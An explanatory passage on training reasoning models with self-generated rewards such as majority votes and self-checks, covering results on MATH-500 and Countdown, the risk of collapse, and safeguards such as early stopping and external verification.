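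The remaining gain need not involve new facts, because a model may learn to use a method it already had on problems where it used to choose a worse one. In mathematics, this can lead to answers that it rarely or never reached before. But more attempts won't give a model a boxer's name that it never learned. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the vote reward added 5 to 17 points on MATH-500, but results on a test of graduate-level science ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 3. The two tests aren't directly comparable, because most of the models started close to chance on the science test, so their majorities were probably wrong more often. Wilson and colleagues also note that Qwen models can improve even when the reward has nothing to do with correctness, so some of the gain may not come from the votes.

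### Adding a check from outside

The 2026 survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes several safeguards against collapse. One rewards agreement across differently worded questions, and another intervenes when right answers start to disappear from the votes. The survey adds that the reward still depends on the model's own answers. Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping training when performance peaks, as measured on a small set of problems with known answers.

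He and colleagues had more success with the game Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding a suitable expression is hard, but checking its value takes only simple arithmetic. They rewarded two Qwen3 models according to the models' own checks of their expressions. The checks became less accurate after about 200 updates and then recovered, while the share of correct solutions kept rising. The checks can still share errors with the solutions because the same model produces both, a problem that could be avoided by using a program to calculate each expression's value.
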